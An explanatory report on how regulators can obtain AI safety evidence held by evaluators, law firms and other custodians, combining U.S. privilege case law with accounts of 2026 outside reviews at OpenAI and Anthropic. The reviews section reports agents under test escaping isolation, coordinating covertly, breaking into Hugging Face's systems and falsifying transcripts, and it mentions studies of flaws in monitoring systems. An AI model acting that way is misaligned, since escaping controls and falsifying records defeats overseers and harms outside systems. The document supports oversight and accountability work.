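# Regulators' access to AI safety evidence held by third parties

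## What safety evidence do outsiders hold, and how do regulators ask for it?

AI developers produce a great deal of evidence about the safety of their models, and other organisations hold a growing share of it. Evaluators, which are outside bodies that test models or review safety practices, run experiments and keep the results. Forensic firms reconstruct incidents, law firms collect internal records in order to give advice, and cloud hosts and escrow agents store files. All of these organisations are custodians. A regulator who wants to know whether a model was dangerous, or whether its developer told the truth about it, may find that a custodian has the best evidence. Whether the regulator can obtain it depends on the law of privilege, the agency's statutory powers and contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading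 developers, notes that developers usually write these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms.

### The evidence

Safety evidence can be divided into raw records, which come from the ordinary running or testing of a model, and derived records, which somebody writes later, based on the raw ones.

Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the raw record that developers guard most closely. Anyone who has them, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model again months after an event and ask it questions nobody thought of at the time. An investigator with only the model's outputs is in a weaker position, though how much weaker depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one could see. Extra queries and computing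 power helped more than a deeper view of the model when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. A view of the internal layers was decisive for catching a developer who swaps the model's real answer for its answer to some other input. Regulators have good reason to worry about that kind of swap, but the researchers tested for it on 1,500 small classifiers they had made themselves, not on a commercial model. They also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with ordinary query access did not.

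Testing a model's weights alone can also mislead. A product adds instructions, filters and tools to the model, and Brundage and colleagues warn against judging the whole system from one part of it. A regulator who reruns the weights without the settings the product had at the time may be testing a system no customer ever used.

Evaluation logs and transcripts record what testers asked, what the model answered and how the testers scored it. For AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, a transcript also contains each action and often the model's written reasoning. A regulator can compare these records with a developer's published safety claims to check whether the developer ran the tests it described, how often it ran them and whether it left out bad runs. In the United States, discrepancies can matter legally because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection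 and competition agency, treats a material statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers (FTC, 2025).

Logs can also be unreliable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed the incident, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, all on a small scale. Transcripts also may not show why the models behaved as they did. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges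 independent root-cause investigations*.

Incident records are the alerts, tickets, staff messages and decision notes that people and systems produce when something goes wrong. Logs show what the model did, but enforcement cases are often about when people noticed the problem, whom they told and what they chose to do about it, which can be learned from incident records.

Derived reports save a regulator months of work, and their authors may have seen evidence the regulator never will. How good the reports are depends on how much their authors could see. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they called the lowest level the peak of current practice. At that level, the auditor typically has a few weeks and takes the company's statements largely at face value. A report can also exist in more than one version, so a regulator should ask which one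 it has received. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty.

### Copies, visits and notes

An evaluator's "access to" a model can mean different things. Sometimes the evaluator keeps a copy on its own machines. Escrow is a formal version of this, in which the developer deposits material with a neutral party who must release it under agreed conditions. The copy then remains available whatever happens to the original, and the regulator can approach someone other than the developer.

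In other engagements, the outsider only inspects material on the developer's systems, as METR's reviewers did at OpenAI's offices. Brundage and colleagues recommend several such arrangements, including monitored company laptops and "clean rooms", isolated environments that companies already use to examine each other's books before a merger. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, have tried a more technical variant in which evaluations run inside secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, so far only with small systems outside production.

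Evaluators who examine raw records during a visit leave those records behind. They take away their notes, analyses and drafts, perhaps with a few excerpts that the contract allows, and many outsiders never hold anything more. Readers of a press release about "independent review" could easily miss this. A regulator that serves an order on a visiting evaluator should expect to receive these derived records rather than raw logs, unless the law treats the evaluator as still controlling material it can no longer access.

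Developers have their own reasons to give outsiders access. The most obvious is credibility, since few people are convinced by a company's assessment of itself. Brundage and colleagues expect a rigorous audit to reassure business customers, insurers and government buyers. They add that a company can use a favourable audit in court as evidence that it followed good practice. A copy deposited with a third party can also survive the company's bankruptcy or a careless deletion.

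An outside copy of a developer's records guards against loss and tampering, but it also gives thieves another target, which is a reason to prefer visits to copies. Goyal and colleagues add that developers resist deeper access for fear of exposing trade secrets and personal data. A developer may also route records through a law firm in the hope that legal privilege will cover them, and this motive causes most of the legal difficulty. The developer commissions one test to publish the result and another to get advice it can keep confidential, and the same log can serve both purposes.

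### How regulators ask

The weakest instrument is a voluntary request, which the recipient may decline or answer only in part. Even a voluntary answer can have consequences. The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, sole competence over certain AI systems. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for these systems, a company has no duty to answer a "simple" request, but the office can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. In late August 2026, the AI Office also sent letters headed "Simple request for information" to providers of general-purpose models. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler cautions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these may not have been simple requests. For those models, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require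 documents, with possible fines for incorrect or incomplete information.

Under a statutory reporting duty, a developer must tell the regulator when a defined event occurs, without being asked. What gets reported therefore depends largely on how the law defines the event. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most capable models, requires them to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues say this term covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They note that the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of an evaluation, triggered no mandatory report.

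Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that her officials had received incident reports under the European duty but still lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. They had therefore sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, a Portuguese news report by ECO, 2026). She also said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. That seems the more serious problem, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed, though an outsider with the raw logs might still find it.

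An inspection power lets officials examine the premises, the systems or the model themselves, instead of relying on what the developer chooses to show them. For example, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient.

A regulator's strongest option is a demand that a court can enforce, and the FTC has several. It can subpoena a person to testify or hand over existing documents. A civil investigative demand, which the FTC can issue before any lawsuit, can also require physical objects, written reports and answers to questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order a company to report in writing on its practices and its relations with other companies, even for a general study with no law-enforcement purpose.

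In guidance to businesses, the FTC calls the civil investigative demand a form of compulsory process, but it needs a court order to enforce one. The recipient may first petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand. If the petition fails and the recipient still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal district court for an order, and a recipient who defies that order faces penalties for contempt. (A company that defaults on a 6(b) order also faces a daily penalty once notice and a thirty-day grace period have passed.) In October 2026 the agency sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

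Legal power to demand evidence does not necessarily bring deeper access. METR's reviewers saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's invitation, which may be more than many formal demands would yield. But when access is voluntary, the company sets its limits and can withdraw it.

### Privileged, confidential, or neither

Regulators normally cannot obtain privileged material, even with a court-backed demand. Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. European and British sources call the wider protection legal professional privilege. Work-product protection is an American rule that covers material prepared because of expected litigation. It is weaker, since the other side can overcome it by showing enough need. Waiver is the loss of either protection, usually because the holder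 has shown the material to an outsider.

Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, governs waiver of attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. It briefly defines both, but each definition refers to the protection that "applicable law provides", so the rule does not itself determine what counts as privileged. A U.S. Congress report on the bill behind the rule states that the bill changes the consequences of an inadvertent disclosure and leaves unchanged the law on whether the information was protected.

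A developer has to establish that a protection attached to AI evidence before it can argue that sharing the material did not waive that protection. The first step looks difficult for many raw records, such as test logs and model weights. Test software writes logs whether or not anyone has consulted a lawyer, and weights are a product, so neither is, on its face, a request for legal advice or preparation for trial.

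They may well be trade secrets, but trade secrecy is a different and much weaker protection. *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) concerned a demand that the Federal Reserve publish its monthly trading instructions without delay. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that confidential commercial information enjoys some protection, but quoted a standard treatise: "there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets and similar confidential information". Judges weigh the owner's interest in secrecy against the need for disclosure, and can issue a protective order that restricts how the parties disclose the material.

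The Court was discussing evidence in lawsuits, not agency investigations. Still, the FTC Act has its own provisions for keeping what companies hand over confidential, which makes secrecy a less convincing reason to refuse outright. A nondisclosure agreement between a developer and an evaluator doesn't make a log privileged, and it doesn't bind a regulator that never signed it. For weights, the realistic dispute is probably over who may inspect them, where, and on whose machines.

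### An invented case

Suppose a developer has deposited a copy of a model's weights and the raw logs of its tests with an evaluator. The model then causes an incident. The developer sends its incident records to a law firm, has a forensic firm write a report, and receives a legal memo about its possible liability. A regulator opens an inquiry.

| Item | Holder | Type of record | What the regulator hopes to learn |
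|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Evaluator | Raw | Whether the model behaves the same way again, and why |
| Test logs | Evaluator | Raw | What the model did in testing, before the incident |
| Incident records | Law firm | Mostly raw | Who knew what, and when |
| Forensic report | Forensic firm and developer | Derived | An expert reconstruction of events |
| Legal memo | Developer and its lawyers | Derived | How the developer saw its legal position |

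For each item, the regulator needs to know whether privilege or work-product protection covers it, whom the regulator can order to produce it (the developer, the custodian, or both), and whether an authentic copy still exists.

An item's claim to privilege does not determine whether the regulator needs it or can still get it. The memo has the strongest claim, but the regulator could probably do without it most easily. The weights have hardly any claim, but an order to produce them may come too late if the evaluator deleted its copy when the contract ended and the developer has since replaced the model. The incident records are a harder case. Engineers wrote them in the course of ordinary work, but the only complete set may now be held by a law firm, which will reply that it holds them for a client.

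## What have AI developers let outsiders see or keep, and on what terms?

Real developers have mostly given outsiders less than the hypothetical developer did, which left a copy of its weights and its test logs with an evaluator. In the best-known arrangements of 2026, outsiders worked at the developer's offices or on its computers, and the raw records stayed with the developer. The contracts are unpublished, so the public knows their terms only from the parties' statements and press reports.

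### The Hugging Face review

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine what the agents involved had done and why. About 700 agents took part in the attack, after finding a way to communicate with one another while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks.

METR has described the terms of this review in unusual detail. OpenAI first offered the reviewers two days on its premises, but they got six, over three visits between July 30 and August 16. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for one of these, whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. It also limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded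 similar behaviour in training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after July 13. The agreement also left out the company's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned fixes, which are probably what a regulator would most want to know about.

The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on data that OpenAI's staff supplied on request. On the first visit they started with about 80 transcripts and later received some 200 more, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers suspected that a lot was missing, and when OpenAI repeated their analysis, it found that the set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search that the reviewers could check, and provided almost 1,200 transcripts that partly overlapped with the earlier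 ones. The reviewers then took 100 random messages that agents had sent and looked for the action that produced each one. They found it for 93, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity.

This history shows that an outsider could easily write a confident report from a third of the evidence, though nothing in it suggests that OpenAI was hiding transcripts. A regulator that receives a developer's selection of logs could run the same kind of completeness test if it also gets an independent list of events to sample from.

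By the end, the reviewers had worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. On August 1, OpenAI sent the reviewers' unfinished draft and some supporting material to the reviewers' own accounts, and they continued editing off the premises. METR and Redwood therefore probably hold drafts, correspondence and excerpts, while the full transcripts remain with OpenAI.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers marked gaps in the text, including details of how the main model was trained and used, and said OpenAI had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on three drafts, and the reviewers changed structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out on the same day as theirs. A regulator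 interested in how the findings evolved would want the reviewers' drafts, which OpenAI and the reviewers have both had copies of.

Critics thought the review was not thorough enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called it "not exactly a complete study", citing the short visits and how much of the reading the reviewers had left to AI agents. Some readers objected online that the agents in the attack had begun coordinating before the dates OpenAI chose, and that the reviewers should have insisted on the earlier records or withdrawn. The reviewers had disclosed most of this themselves. Their AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and the reviewers said they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also argued that people could not have read so much material in the time available.

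In a footnote to the report, the reviewers write that they were conscious that the exercise might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. An evaluator that depends on developers to invite it back has a reason to be tactful that an agency with compulsory powers does not.

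### Company laptops

OpenAI kept even tighter control of the evidence in a second review, which overlapped with the first. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. It is unclear whether they kept a copy of the full report.

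In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR may publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up any veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly describe those redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

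Press accounts differ on whether METR can see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists all three as off limits to METR, and Infobae likewise describes them as exceptions to what staff may share. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may redact the same categories, but only certain details of architecture, from what METR publishes. Both could be true, and only the contract could settle what METR may see. The difference matters because if METR can read a legal memo but not publish it, a regulator might be able to get the memo from METR, and someone could argue that Anthropic gave up privilege by sharing it. Neither is possible if METR never sees the memo.

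Anthropic's outside reviewers fall into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. In the lowest, an outside group investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. An unfavourable review from the lowest tier might never become public, and a regulator would have to know that it existed before asking for it.

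Anthropic compared the top tier to the examiners that banking supervisors station inside large banks. The two are more alike in office space and laptops than in legal position, because a bank examiner works for the state and METR is there by agreement.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's report of November 5, 2026, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had studied internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, and it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The narrow redaction categories announced in October apparently did not apply to this project. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic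 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it.

METR did have a right to disclose whether Anthropic had used this power and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to its redaction statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost. METR concedes in the statement that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz singles out one part of the missing material, the Anthropic-specific evidence on what might slow further progress.

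Anthropic does not seem to have suppressed unwelcome conclusions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR reported that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration in AI development. Readers can see that finding but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the redactions were made because the material was commercially sensitive and because an exact account of what drives the speed-up might help other developers go faster, worsening the risk METR was studying. The second reason is a serious argument against publication, but it has much less force against showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence.

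Anthropic must have seen the material it marked for removal, so a fuller text than the public one presumably existed, and a regulator could start by seeking that text. METR's notes might be hard to use. Anthropic identified its unreleased models to METR as "Model 2", "Model 3" and so on, and METR understood that the company used other names internally, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An agency holding METR's file would need Anthropic's help to work out which model each number referred to.

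An outsider can also check what a developer has redacted from its own document. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials, and METR commented on the redactions in the public version.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe what each will do. Some of the work concerns checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions).

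| Assessor | Subject | Material it may see | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; agreed claims only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study awaits agreement on scope |
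| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the model's internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the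 removal makes it harder for readers to judge the report.

Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo's interview notes could therefore contain statements that appear in neither of its reports, which may make the notes more valuable to a regulator than the reports.

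Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to the same outlet that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. An investigator who wants those messages therefore still has to get them from OpenAI. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired object more strongly. They had worked closely on the Hugging Face review, and Mowshowitz reports that they think the new structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. OpenAI's stated reason for firing them was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

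OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

### Who decides what the public sees

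Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to a Reuters report summarised in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They feared that findings would leak trade secrets and that evaluators working inside the company might take what they had learned to a rival. Evaluators replied that the information a company most wants to protect may be what they need to judge a model's risks. For instance, knowing how a model was trained can help explain why it misbehaves. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and let evaluators tell the public about redactions and limits on access.

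The companies' case for secrecy is strongest for details such as architecture and training methods, which a competitor could use at once. Redaction protects those reasonably well. Secrecy seems a weaker reason for a company to choose an evaluator's questions, dates or interviewees, since the company could let the evaluator look widely and redact the sensitive parts afterwards. Developers can reply that evaluators would still remember what they had read. Supervised devices and confidentiality duties reduce that risk but do not eliminate it, so some limits on access would remain reasonable even if companies gave up control over publication.

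These disputes are mostly about what evaluators may tell the public. A company's right to redact a report does not require the evaluator to delete its notes, and a regulator can infer little from that right about what the evaluator still has.

### What evaluators keep on their own systems

Developers let METR test some unreleased models from its own systems, and METR's evaluation platform restricts each researcher to transcripts from models they have permission to see. METR must therefore hold some of those transcripts, at least for a time. It published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, about two weeks before the attack in the Hugging Face case. Any transcripts it kept from that evaluation could help show what warning signs were visible before the attack.

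METR's confidentiality policy, which it outlined publicly in February 2026, has six levels, from public to information that only a small group inside the organisation may see. Staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use the codename even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only researchers working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's answers, and they keep their code for that evaluation in a separate private copy. These rules are sensible protection against leaks, but they also mean that a search of METR's files for a model's commercial name could miss the relevant records, and that few employees could explain those records.

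Material that outsiders hold is at risk of theft. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

The outline contains no rule on how long METR keeps a developer's records or what it does if a court or agency demands them. METR may have such rules in its full policy or in its contracts, but it has published neither. The public accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements omit these rules too, and they don't specify who owns an evaluator's notes or whether the evaluator must return or destroy its material when the work ends.

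The undisclosed terms matter most when an evaluator runs the test itself. The security firm Irregular ran a test for Meta that led to an incident, and the original records may be on Irregular's own systems. In that case, Meta might have only what Irregular chose or was obliged to send it. If the contract required Irregular to delete its files after delivering a report, the originals could be lost without anyone intending to obstruct an inquiry. Confidentiality agreements commonly require a party that receives a legal demand to warn the other party before complying, which gives the other party time to object. It is not publicly known whether Irregular or any of the other evaluators has promised a developer such a warning.

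## Do records become privileged when they are given to a lawyer?

Under American law, an existing record does not become privileged just because its owner gives it to a lawyer. A regulator that could have demanded the record from the developer can demand it from the developer's law firm. Privilege may still cover the letter sent with the record and the lawyer's notes on it. A law firm can also delay the regulator's access for a long time by resisting the demand.

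### The accountants' papers

In the leading case, *Fisher v. United States* (1976), Justice White wrote the Supreme Court's opinion on two tax disputes with similar facts. Agents of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, had interviewed several taxpayers. Soon afterwards, the taxpayers collected papers their accountants had prepared and gave them to lawyers they had hired to help with the investigation. The papers included workpapers, copies of tax returns and analyses of income and expenses. The IRS summoned the lawyers to produce them, and the lawyers refused. One appeals court sided with the IRS and another with the taxpayers.

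The lawyers relied partly on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from compelling a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. White held that a summons to a lawyer does not compel the client to do anything. The client still has his right, but the government can get the papers without him. The Court had reached the same result in 1973 for records a taxpayer had left with her accountant.

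White then considered the purpose of attorney-client privilege. The law protects what clients disclose to get legal advice because they would hide information from their lawyers if the government could then get it from the lawyers. But privilege also keeps relevant evidence out of court, so White would apply it only where clients would otherwise withhold information. A client loses nothing by showing his lawyer an existing document that the government could already have demanded from him, so privilege does not cover it.

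The same reasoning helps a client who could lawfully have refused to produce the document himself, because he would be worse off for having consulted a lawyer if the lawyer then had to give it up. White therefore accepted that attorney-client privilege protects such a document in the lawyer's hands, as long as the client handed it over to get legal advice. So although the right against self-incrimination could not protect the lawyers directly, they could refuse to produce the documents under attorney-client privilege if that right would have let the taxpayers refuse.

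The Court decided that the Fifth Amendment would not have protected the taxpayers. The accountants had written the papers voluntarily, so the contents were not the taxpayers' compelled testimony. Justice White acknowledged that handing over papers can be a kind of testimony, because it admits that the papers exist, that the person has them and that he believes they are the ones requested. But the IRS already knew that these papers existed and where they were, and the taxpayers could not vouch for somebody else's work. The lawyers therefore had to produce the papers. White left open whether a person could withhold tax records he had written himself.

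### Why a company cannot use the exception

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) rules out the argument that a law firm can withhold a developer's incident records because the developer could have refused to produce them on self-incrimination grounds. Randy Braswell controlled two companies in which the other directors, his wife and mother, had no real authority. A grand jury ordered him, as president, to produce the companies' books, and he objected that this would incriminate him personally.

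The Court ordered Braswell to comply by a vote of five to four. It had held since 1906 that a corporation has no right against self-incrimination. An officer who keeps a corporation's records holds them on its behalf, so producing them counts as the corporation's act, not his own. Braswell had run the business in his own name until 1980. If he had never incorporated it, he could have tried to show that producing the records would incriminate him. Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that the majority was making a man incriminate himself because the company he worked for had no right against self-incrimination.

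The majority barred prosecutors from telling a jury that Braswell personally had delivered the books. They could still show that his company had, and jurors could infer that its president knew what was in them. The Court also reaffirmed an earlier ruling that a union official who had to produce the union's books could refuse to answer incriminating questions about where they were. An AI company's executive might therefore be entitled to stay silent about an incident but have to hand over the company's records of it.

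Courts have continued to apply *Braswell*. The Justice Department (2019) relied on it in a dispute over grand jury subpoenas for business records, as part of an investigation of money moving between law firms and other companies. A developer can still withhold material that was privileged from the start, such as its legal memo, but it cannot make existing records privileged by sending them to a lawyer.

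### What employees tell the company's lawyers

Companies have strong protection for what their employees tell the company's lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) concerned a drug maker whose accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary was paying government officials to win business. The company's general counsel sent a questionnaire to its managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed the managers and about 33 others. After the company voluntarily reported some of the payments, the IRS demanded the completed questionnaires and the lawyers' interview notes.

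The Court held that the employees' answers were privileged, even when they came from people outside senior management, because those are often the people who know what happened. But the privilege did not cover the facts behind the answers. An employee need not reveal what she told the lawyer about a payment, but she cannot refuse to tell the government whether she made it merely because she has also told the lawyer. The IRS had a list of the employees involved and had already interviewed about 25 of them. The Court conceded that reading the lawyers' files would have been more convenient, but did not consider that a good enough reason to open them.

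Some litigants read this as permission to see a lawyer's notes whenever the notes contain facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who sought the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her disability claim. The law firm considers this a misreading, and *Upjohn* supports that view, since the government failed to get the lawyers' notes in that case.

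Suppose that, in an AI inquiry, an engineer tells the company's lawyer that she saw a warning on Monday and ignored it. The regulator cannot demand the lawyer's record of that conversation. It can ask the engineer when she saw the warning, and it can demand the warning itself, which the monitoring software produced before anyone called a lawyer.

### A regulator against a law firm

*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Covington & Burling, LLP* (2023), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned a regulator's demand for information held by a law firm. Hackers had spent about four months in the network of Covington, a large Washington firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, wanted to know whether anyone had traded on stolen information and whether companies had misled investors about the attack. In March 2022 it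 served a subpoena with ten requests, and Covington largely complied with nine. The remaining request, which covered 298 companies, sought the names of affected clients, details of what the hackers had done with their files, and the firm's messages to them about the attack. The SEC eventually offered to accept the names alone, but Covington still refused, and the SEC went to court in January 2023.

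Covington argued that the names were privileged because they would reveal which clients had received its advice about the attack. It had already told the SEC that it had written to every affected client offering to discuss it, and most had then done so. Judge Amit Mehta answered that privilege protects what a client and a lawyer say to each other, not the fact that they spoke. Covington also called the demand a fishing expedition that violated the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, since the SEC had no evidence of wrongdoing by the firm or its clients. Mehta applied the usual test for an SEC subpoena, which requires a relevant purpose, a limited scope and a reasonable burden, and saw no reason to make it stricter for a law firm.

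Even so, Mehta ordered Covington to disclose only seven of the 298 names. The firm's lawyers had spent nearly 500 hours reviewing the files and had concluded that the hackers had not reached market-sensitive information about the other 291 companies. The SEC complained that it could not check this. Mehta replied that every agency has to rely on a recipient's good faith, and that the SEC could ask the court for an independent evaluation if it doubted the result. AI regulators may find this part of the ruling discouraging, because a law firm shrank a demand by doing its own analysis, and the agency had to accept that analysis or go back to court.

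Covington and the SEC agreed not to appeal. In September 2023 the judge approved a deal for Covington to give the SEC six of the names under a protective order, according to Law360's *Covington, SEC Stipulate To Confidential Release Of 6 Clients’ Names* (2023). Securities Docket, a daily newsletter, notes that those six clients had consented. The seventh client appealed under a pseudonym but dropped the appeal in March 2024, according to Law360's *Covington Client Dismisses D.C. Circuit Appeal Of SEC Disclosure Order* (2024). No higher court ruled on the case, so other judges are free to disagree with Mehta.

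### The invented case

In the hypothetical case, the law firm holds only the incident records. If the developer also sends it the weights and test logs, the firm must produce all of this material on a valid demand, except any part that was already privileged. This is because the material existed before the firm received it, and the developer could not have refused to produce it on grounds of self-incrimination. The forensic report is different because it was written after the incident, perhaps at a lawyer's request.

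Some of the incident records may be engineers' conversations with an AI chatbot about what had gone wrong. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on similar records in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026). Heppner, whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. Rakoff found that the exchanges were not privileged when Heppner made them, and that sharing them with lawyers had not "alchemically changed" them into privileged ones. He added that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

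Later courts have disagreed about whether such material can count as work product. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026), a law firm's guide from October, reports that several courts have protected it, mostly for people representing themselves. The guide still warns companies that sending a chatbot exchange to a lawyer does not protect it retroactively. An engineer's chat during the incident has a weaker claim to protection than Heppner's reports, because she was probably trying to fix the model rather than prepare a defence.

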